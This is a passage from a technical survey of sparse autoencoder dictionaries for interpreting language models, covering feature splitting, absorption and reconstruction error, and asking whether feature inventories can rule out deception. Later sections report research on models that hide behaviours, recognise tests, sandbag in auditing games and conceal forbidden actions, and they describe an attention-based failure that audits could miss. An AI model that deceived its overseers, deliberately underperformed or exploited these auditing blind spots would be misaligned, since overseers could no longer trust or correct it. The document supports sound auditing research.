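Latents in the wider dictionaries were active less often, as one would expect if they represented rarer features. But much of this drop follows simply from having more latents. In a dictionary of $M$ latents, the average latent is active on a fraction $L_0/M$ of tokens, so with an $L_0$ of 50 the average falls from one token in 328 in the narrowest dictionary to one in about 10,500 in the widest. The same would happen if the widest dictionary had only split each latent in the narrowest into 32 more specific ones. Some latents that are active very often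 also remained at every width.

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues give an example of what a wider dictionary can add. They took a latent for historical events that harmed humanity from the narrower dictionary for the residual stream after layer 15, and looked at the latents with the most similar directions. The dictionary with about 128,000 latents had one that was active only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the dictionaries with about 32,000 was a general one for historical movements. The paper concludes that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features, but the Brexit latent could instead be a finer version of the general one, and comparing descriptions doesn't settle which it is.

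### Separating new latents from finer ones

A better test is to add a latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow one and see whether the reconstruction improves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call this stitching. Let $e$ be the narrow dictionary's error on some token, and let the new latent have activation $f$ and a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1. Adding it changes the squared error to

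$$\lVert e - f\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot e) + f^2 .$$

If the narrow dictionary misses the latent's content completely, $\mathbf{d}\cdot e$ is about $f$ and the squared error falls by about $f^2$. If it already represents that content, $\mathbf{d}\cdot e$ is near zero and the squared error rises by about $f^2$, because the sum now includes the content twice. Leask and colleagues call latents that lower the average error novel latents. The others are reconstruction latents, which can replace similar latents in the narrow dictionary.

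Testing every combination would take too long, so a latent instead counts as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below some threshold with every direction in the narrow dictionary. The threshold that best matched the effect on the error was 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

The GPT-2 experiments used eight dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 8. The narrowest had 768 latents and the second narrowest had 1,536, of which 657 had no close counterpart in the narrowest. One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, reconstruction error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the narrower dictionary and 0.29 for the wider one. Between dictionaries of the same width, 94 percent of latents had a close counterpart, so variation between training runs can't explain most of the 657.

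Adding all the novel latents lowered the narrower dictionary's error by almost 10 percent. The two dictionaries' errors differ by about 18 percent, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. Exchanging the remaining latents for their counterparts almost always reduced L0. The researchers could move gradually from one dictionary to the next, up to a width of 12,288, by adding novel latents and exchanging the others. The same procedure worked between Gemma Scope's dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

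The gain from each doubling gets smaller as the dictionaries grow.

| Latents (GPT-2 Small, layer 8) | L0 | Squared error | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% |

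Stitching therefore shows that the narrow dictionaries tested are incomplete, but it can't show that the widest one is complete without a still wider dictionary for comparison.

### Splitting and the search for canonical units

Wider dictionaries also split content that narrower ones already capture into finer detail, an effect called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two related latents in the next and eleven in the largest. If splitting were the only effect of width, one could choose a width simply by deciding how much detail one wanted.

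But wide dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although they contain no new information. In the stitching experiments, some latents in the wider dictionary resembled several latents in the narrower one, as this account predicts.

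To look for parts within latents, Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with E. In a test, a language model read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the latent out of five. It was right 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary narrow dictionary for the same layer.

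The researchers define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members have no smaller parts. They conclude that no single width is likely to provide such a set, because narrow dictionaries leave content out and wide ones contain latents that can be broken into smaller parts. They advise users to try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. When they tested how well single latents identify known properties of a text, the best width depended on the dataset.

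The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. The breakdown also does not show that the model itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. Leask and colleagues studied only two models, used no dictionary as wide as Anthropic's, and leave open whether canonical units exist.

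### Absorption

When a feature splits, its latents together still cover it. Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent seems to represent a general feature but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in Gemma Scope when they studied the first letters of words.

A dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Another latent, for "short" in its various spellings, is active there instead. Its direction has only about a fifth of the first latent's alignment with "starts with S", but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing it after taking the "starts with S" component out of its direction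 had no significant effect. The reconstruction therefore still contained the first-letter information, but in a latent that anyone would label "short".

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. In a toy example, feature A is present 25 percent of the time and feature B 5 percent of the time, always together with A. With one latent for each, the average number of active latents is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. If the latent for B instead has the direction A + B, and the latent for A is inactive whenever B is present, the reconstruction is equally good but the average falls to $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, it learned the second arrangement. When the features occurred independently, it learned a separate latent for each.

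Absorption appeared in every one of the hundreds of dictionaries tested, including those with 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. Widening a dictionary can therefore add a missing latent for a rare word but stop the latent for a more general feature from firing on that word.

To separate absorption from ordinary splitting, the method first identifies split latents, such as a pair at layer 0 where one is active on words that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on words that start with a capital "L". It then counts absorption only where all such latents are inactive, a linear classifier (a probe) can still read the first letter from the activation, and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. This misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly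 active, so the true rate is probably higher. The method also stops working after layer 17, because attention has already moved the information to a later token.

Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which requires the first latents in a dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. This should make absorption less likely, because a specific latent near the end of the dictionary can't compensate for a general one near the start. Chanin and colleagues ran their tests before Gemma Scope 2 existed.

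### What the error contains

If reconstruction error consisted only of features too rare to have a latent, it would shrink toward zero as dictionaries grew. Earlier measurements suggested that it levels off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what remains, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They collected about 247,000 activations and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation itself:

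$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n(x).$$

The first term is the linear error, and $n(x)$ is the nonlinear error, which no such matrix can predict. If a dictionary has no latents for some features, the missing part lies along those features' fixed directions, and a matrix can predict much of it from $x$. Absent features should therefore appear mainly in the linear error.

The matrix typically predicted about half of the variance in the error vectors, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. For most dictionaries, a linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. Large and small dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens.

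In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error hardly changed as a share of the activation's variance. At other layers, that share seemed to fall somewhat with width, though there were few dictionaries to compare. Engels and colleagues extended the curves for layer 20 of the 9B model and projected that some linear error would remain even at very large widths, assuming the trend continues beyond the dictionaries they had.

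They also tested whether the nonlinear error contains ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't yet learned. They trained one new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing no such features, but they are too small to show it.

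Nonlinear error could come from the model, for instance if it represents something in a way that no sum of a few directions can express. It could also come from the SAE's encoder, which may activate the wrong latents even if the dictionary contains the right ones. To test the second explanation, the researchers kept the dictionary and chose its active latents with a slower, more accurate search. Total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same. A poor choice of latents is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of nonlinear error, though the search was approximate.

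The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered lost prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to that part's size. Latents from the preceding layer's dictionaries predicted at most about 10 percent of the total error, so most of it would remain unexplained in a circuit.

More recent measurements, such as those for the Qwen3-8B-Base transcoder, show that the errors are still large but say less about what they contain. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues tried to make the error less harmful. They trained a few of the finished dictionaries further to minimise

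$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},$$

where MSE is the squared error and KL measures how far splicing in the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. This favours features that affect the next token, so a dictionary can score better while still omitting whatever has little effect on the model's predictions for the training text.

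### The loss from one dictionary

He et al. replaced the residual stream after layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with the reconstruction from their 128,000-latent dictionary, which raised the model's prediction loss by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the correct next token fell by about 15 percent in a typical case, since $e^{-0.162} \approx 0.85$. In the instruction-tuned model, tested on chat logs, the same replacement raised the loss by 0.090. They caution that predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors, so the smaller increase doesn't mean the dictionary suits that model better.

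The percentage of loss recovered makes such errors look smaller. Leask and colleagues list 98.3 percent for Gemma Scope's dictionary with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a baseline in which the residual stream is set to zero. Zeroing the stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed. If that raised the loss by 10, a dictionary that recovered 98.3 percent would still raise it by 0.17.

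### Replacing many layers at once

One might multiply 0.162 by Llama's 32 layers and get a total of 5.2. Apart from the fact that the layers differ, this is neither an estimate nor an upper limit, because errors at different layers interact. If errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ at two sites are small and would separately add losses $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, together they add roughly

$$\Delta_{12} \approx \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + e_1^{\top} H_{12}\, e_2 ,$$

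where $H_{12}$ describes how the effect of one error depends on the other. Single-site tests contain no information about the last term, which can have either sign.

Suppose two residual-stream dictionaries omit the same feature, and splicing in either one raises the model's loss by 0.1. Splicing in both may also raise it by only 0.1, because the second can't remove what the first has already removed. Now suppose an attention block and an MLP each promote "board" strongly enough on their own for the model to predict it. An error in one block barely raises the loss, but errors in both stop the model from predicting "board".

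Low losses at single attention or MLP sites are especially misleading. Gemma 2 2B has 52 such blocks. As a simple model, suppose that their outputs are equally large and unrelated, and that they add up to the residual stream. If one dictionary misses 20 percent of its block's output, the error is about 0.4 percent of the final stream. If dictionaries replace all 52 outputs, and their errors are unrelated and of the same relative size, the error rises to 20 percent.

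The formula also treats $e_2$ as fixed, but the first replacement changes the input to the second dictionary. That dictionary was trained on the original model's activations and may activate the wrong latents on altered ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe this problem in their test on an 18-layer model, where replacing every MLP left half of the top predictions unchanged. They got that result with their largest cross-layer transcoder for the model. Smaller ones did worse, as did transcoders trained separately for each layer. The test doesn't include errors from attention dictionaries because the original attention blocks stayed in place and computed new patterns from the altered stream.

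A match rate also can't be converted into added loss. The replacement could keep the same top token but halve its probability, or change the top token when two candidates were almost equally likely. The closest figure for a whole model is the 0.23 rise in loss under Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition. They trained all the pieces together to preserve the model's output. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries were trained separately, and nothing in their training limits the loss they add when used together.

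## Whether a suite can support a claim to list every feature

The idea of checking a model by going through all its features is older than the suites. Anthropic researchers developed it in early work on superposition, the theory that a network can store more features than its activations have dimensions. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and thought that enumerating its features would be a significant step toward this. They also noted that a model that represents the world will represent its unpleasant parts, and that it needs some notion of deception to follow a crime novel. It might therefore be more useful to find that none of the model's deception features takes part in certain circuits than to hope that it has no such features.

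The first successful dictionaries increased optimism. In 2023, Anthropic said in *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be engineering rather than science. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

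In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher writing for himself, examines the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith isn't sure how many researchers would defend this assumption, but argues that any plan to list the features and check each for safety depends on some version of it.

For a suite to support such a plan, four premises have to be true:

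1. Every site that matters has a dictionary.
2. Each dictionary has a latent for every feature at its site.
3. The latents and the model's weights together explain the computation.
4. The texts used to train and label the dictionaries cover the situations that worry the auditor.

If they all hold, a property that is missing from the list is missing from the model.

### Coverage of sites

Further work could repair this premise more easily than the others. The suites have no dictionaries for how attention patterns form, and Gemma 2 27B has no dictionaries at all at most of its layers. An analyst could compute the missing quantities from the suites, but the suites don't list them, and an inventory needs an entry for everything the model uses.

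A better defence is that OpenMOSS has already released sparse replacements for every attention block and MLP of Qwen3-1.7B. Others could cover larger models in the same way, but full coverage would not make the remaining premises less doubtful.

### Harmful intent and other missing latents

The original Gemma Scope paper said that SAEs miss features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team tested whether their dictionaries could be used to detect harmful intent, which an auditor would want to find, in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They compared linear probes trained on the model's residual stream at layer 20 with classifiers that could use only SAE latents.

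The training set had 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, some with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not been trained on. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the hard test. A classifier with a single latent could not fit the training set. One with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the hard test, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream also did significantly worse than one trained on the stream itself, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded information about harmful intent.

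Smith and Rajamanoharan's team suggests that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. If so, the probe combined many other concepts, and the dictionary wasn't missing a latent. That would preserve the premise but make the inventory less useful to an auditor who wanted to know whether the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They do, but a search for one latent with that meaning would have failed.

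Even a perfectly trained dictionary could be incomplete, because it describes each activation as one sum, while a model may use features that don't fit into the same sum. Suppose the residual stream at each object is one colour direction plus one shape direction, with the three colours and three shapes from the discussion of splitting. An attention head can detect "blue" in this vector with a dot product, and an MLP neuron can detect "blue square" with a dot product and a threshold. The model could use all six simple features and all nine combinations in this way. But the six alone are enough to rebuild every vector, and so are the nine, so nothing in the training objective would make a dictionary learn all fifteen.

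This difficulty would not arise if the entries were the model's own neurons, because those can all be listed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's two directions of activation separately. About 90 percent of these directions had one main job, another 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models.

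Cammarata's essay recommends studying neurons and circuits directly and regards extracting lists of hypothesised features as a detour. It also warns that its percentages depend on how one treats weak activations. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Even by the essay's figures, a model with a million neurons would have tens of thousands of cases that nobody understands. A full list of neurons would leave out the query-key matches too, because attention scores are not neurons.

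### Rules that no latent stands for

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. It argues that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations. In the coloured shapes example, nine latents for the combinations might describe the data very well, although the model's later layers use only colour and shape.

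Transcoders were meant to tie latents to computation, and there is good evidence that they do this for some latents, mostly in late layers. Interventions also provide evidence, because if changing a latent changes the model's behaviour as predicted, later layers evidently use something along that latent's direction. They may, however, use it as part of a different feature from the one the label describes.

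Smith goes further and questions whether a model has a feature for everything it has learned. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system acts in accordance with a rule although no part of the system represents that rule. For example, a chess network might produce legal knight moves through many circuits and heuristics, without any feature for how knights move.

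Lin and colleagues' knight unit in Leela Chess Zero complicates this example because it is a separate component for part of the rule. But the unit misses many of the relevant cases. Finding it also required a dictionary that connects squares, while most of the suites' dictionaries describe one position at a time.

The worrying case for an auditor is a model that tends to deceive because of how its ordinary features interact. The suite would have no latent for that tendency, just as it would have none for the knight's move in the hypothetical chess network. Attribution graphs and query-key attributions can reveal such interactions, but the inventory then has to list interactions as well as features, and there are far more interactions than features.

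### The choice of texts

Dictionaries learn from a sample of text, and people label the latents by reading passages from a similar sample. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire's work on neurons by recalling that researchers wanted interpretability to help explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. One finding under discussion is that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. Average loss can't show whether the removed activations matter in the rare cases an auditor cares about.

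A defender could answer that a model must handle new situations with parts it has already learned, so a dictionary trained on varied text may already have the right latents. The harmful-intent experiments give this some support, since adding the probes' own prompts to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference. But adding the model's replies to users, which were not in the original chat dictionaries' training data, did help.

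The labels given to latents depend on the texts even more than the latents themselves do. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the passages where they were most active suggested more specific meanings. A latent might also act as a counter in an internal procedure, like a loop variable in a program. It would have a clear function but no consistent relation to the text, so someone reading its top passages would probably dismiss it as noise.

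### What one latent can prove

Showing that a model represents something requires none of the four premises. If a latent is active on many kinds of deception, inactive on similar honest passages, and changes the model's behaviour as expected when a researcher strengthens it, that is good evidence that the model represents deception. This is true even if the dictionary is narrow and inaccurate and covers only one layer.

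*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that scores for how well an automatic description matches a latent's activity fail to separate trained models from models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a feature unless an intervention or a comparison with a random model supports it. Nor does a deception latent show that the model deceives anyone, since a model can represent deception without practicing it.

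The claim that no such feature exists depends on all four premises, and one can calculate how much doubt about them weakens it. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial probability that the model has some feature, and let $r$ be the chance that a search of the list would find it if it were there. If the search never produces a false alarm, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{not found}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{1-p\,r} .$$

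Suppose that $p$ is 20 percent, and that each premise has a 90 percent chance of holding for this feature, given that the ones before it hold. Then $r$ is $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, and an unsuccessful search lowers the probability from 20 to about 8 percent. If $r$ were 99 percent, the probability would fall to about 0.25 percent.

So an incomplete list is still some evidence that a feature is absent. But nobody knows $r$ for a feature like deception. The nearest measured figure is about 60 percent, for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a place name is much easier to recognise. The value of $r$ also can't be higher than the least reliable premise allows. If the feature the auditor is looking for exists only in attention scores, and the list doesn't cover those, $r$ is zero and the probability stays at 20 percent no matter how long the auditor searches.

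### Two cities and an account number

A bank might use a language model to answer letters. Each input begins with an instruction to decline requests for account numbers and then names the city of the local branch. Thousands of tokens later, a customer mentions a city and asks for an account number.

One attention head passes the instruction to the end of the text, where the model writes its answer. The head's score for the instruction is always 5. Its score for the branch's city is 9 if the customer named the same city and 1 otherwise, and all other tokens score too low to matter. The instruction's value vector promotes declining, while the value vector of the branch's city is close to zero.

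| Customer's city | Weight on the instruction | Weight on the branch's city | What the head delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 0.982 | 0.018 | Almost the full instruction |
| Same | 0.018 | 0.982 | Almost nothing |

If no other head passes on the instruction, the model gives out the account number whenever the two cities match.

Suppose that the suite's dictionaries are perfect at all three sites. They contain latents for cities, account numbers and declining a request. In a letter from Lisbon to the Lisbon branch, the "Lisbon" latent is active on both city names, as it would be in any text about Lisbon, so neither activation looks unusual.

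Statistics on single latents wouldn't help either. If there are 20 equally common cities and customers write to branches at random, the customer's city matches the branch's in 5 percent of letters. An auditor who looks at all the letters from Lisbon finds that the model reveals the number in 5 percent of them, and finds the same rate for every other customer city and for every branch. Only the combination of the two cities predicts the failure, and this model combines them only in the attention score.

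One possible objection is that a later latent would register the result of the comparison. This is often true. For example, the heads that check a banana's colour pass the result on to later latents. More generally, if the model's answer changes, its final residual stream must have changed, so with perfect dictionaries some latent must be different.

In the bank case, however, the latents that differ are ordinary ones. The "decline" latent is inactive and latents for digits are active, as in every text where the model rightly gives out a number. The list contains this effect but not the condition that caused it. The head acts by failing to deliver something, so it has no output of its own for a latent to represent.

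The objection would hold if the branch's city had a value vector with a distinctive direction. The head's output would then contain that direction only when the cities matched, and a dictionary could learn a "same city" latent, but only if matches were common enough in its training texts. If several heads shared the behaviour, each might also add too little to push a latent in its own layer's attention dictionary past its threshold, though their sum might still show up in the residual stream.

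A query-key table for the head would contain the missing relation, as 20 large weights that pair each city with itself. The auditor would still have to work out why they matter, because models have many heads that match names and this one would look like the others. The weights are dangerous because, through the softmax, more attention to the city reduces attention to the instruction.

### Lower priority for complete explanations

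Google DeepMind's team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority in 2025, after the harmful-intent experiments. The researchers called those results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had found that SAEs first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods did about as well.

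Smith and colleagues thought it clear that current SAEs were far from capturing a canonical set of the model's true concepts, and they doubted whether such a set exists. They also argued that many goals don't require one. An approximate account of a model might be enough to tell whether it is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

They therefore kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring unexplained failures. In their own experiments, the researchers had used the latents to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and had corrected the data before comparing the classifiers. They conceded that they might have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. Exploring failures this way requires only a few informative latents, so gaps elsewhere in the dictionary do little harm.

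By December 2025, when Gemma Scope 2 came out, the team behind it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose problems directly relevant to safety and measure their progress on them. The team released the new suite hoping others would find it useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, team leader Neel Nanda named as an influence an Anthropic study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

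Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models are thinking.

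Most of the reasons concern urgency. Researchers increasingly need to explain real misbehaviour, such as attempts to hide forbidden actions and cyberattacks on actual people and systems. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Lindsey adds that translating activations into text has proved practical, while it has been difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors, though not as a primary defence.

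*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator, made of two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The method avoids fixed labels and doesn't produce a list of features. It also works on residual-stream activations, so it too could miss the match at the bank.

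Judging by their decisions, the two groups behind Gemma Scope and much of the early dictionary work now expect more from tools that find particular problems than from a complete inventory of features. Neither group has shown that such an inventory is impossible.

### Tests of a completeness claim

If a suite of dictionaries were complete, one could discard everything its latents leave out without changing the model's behavior. Nobody has reported a suite that passes this test. Even replacing only the MLPs of an 18-layer model changed half of its top predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested measuring such losses in training compute. By that measure, inserting just one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda agreed in principle but replied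 that the right conversion is hard to find and that researchers don't yet know how to judge an SAE's quality.

Even a small increase in loss would not show that a dictionary is complete. Bushnaq points out that an SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, might still change the loss by just a fraction of a unit. If a missing feature matters on one token in 10 million, and its absence there raises the loss by 5, the average loss rises by 0.0000005. A dictionary could lack 100,000 such features and add only 0.05 to the average, less than a third of what one Llama Scope dictionary added. A useful replacement test would therefore have to include the situations that worry the auditor and measure behaviour there separately.

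Another approach is to plant a behaviour in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. This measures $r$ directly, at least for planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, and many of the models were also trained not to disclose them. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of tools that the researchers can vary.

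The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's outputs. The most effective ones used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several that worked well when tested alone did not make the agent more successful. The natural language autoencoders did better on a different benchmark with one deliberately misaligned model, where agents that used them outperformed the alternatives and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

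SAEs have had only a limited trial in auditing games. Researchers who ran an earlier game concluded that ordinary semantic search was a good baseline for the task they had given an SAE, so the SAE's success was less impressive than it had seemed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests, but it did not use SAEs because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort.

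The researchers tried SAEs after the game. On two of the underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, the most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But similar evidence might have led the team to accuse an innocent model. The team also had no access to the original models, and latents from SAEs trained on different models are generally not comparable. The researchers remained divided on how much SAEs would have helped.

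A perfect record in such a test would support only a limited claim. If auditors found the behaviour in all 56 *AuditBench* models, a miss rate of 5 percent would still be consistent with that result at the usual 95 percent confidence level, since $0.95^{56}$ is about 0.06. Success also depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, with models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. A rate measured on planted behaviours may therefore not apply to behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training.

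To test an inventory specifically, researchers would have to give the auditors only the list of latents, include some models with no planted behaviour, and include some with behaviours like the one at the bank, where the trigger is a match between two ordinary features. None of these tests did that. Such a test would be expensive, because existing dictionaries may not suit an altered model, and the expense of training new ones for each model kept SAEs out of the sandbagging game.
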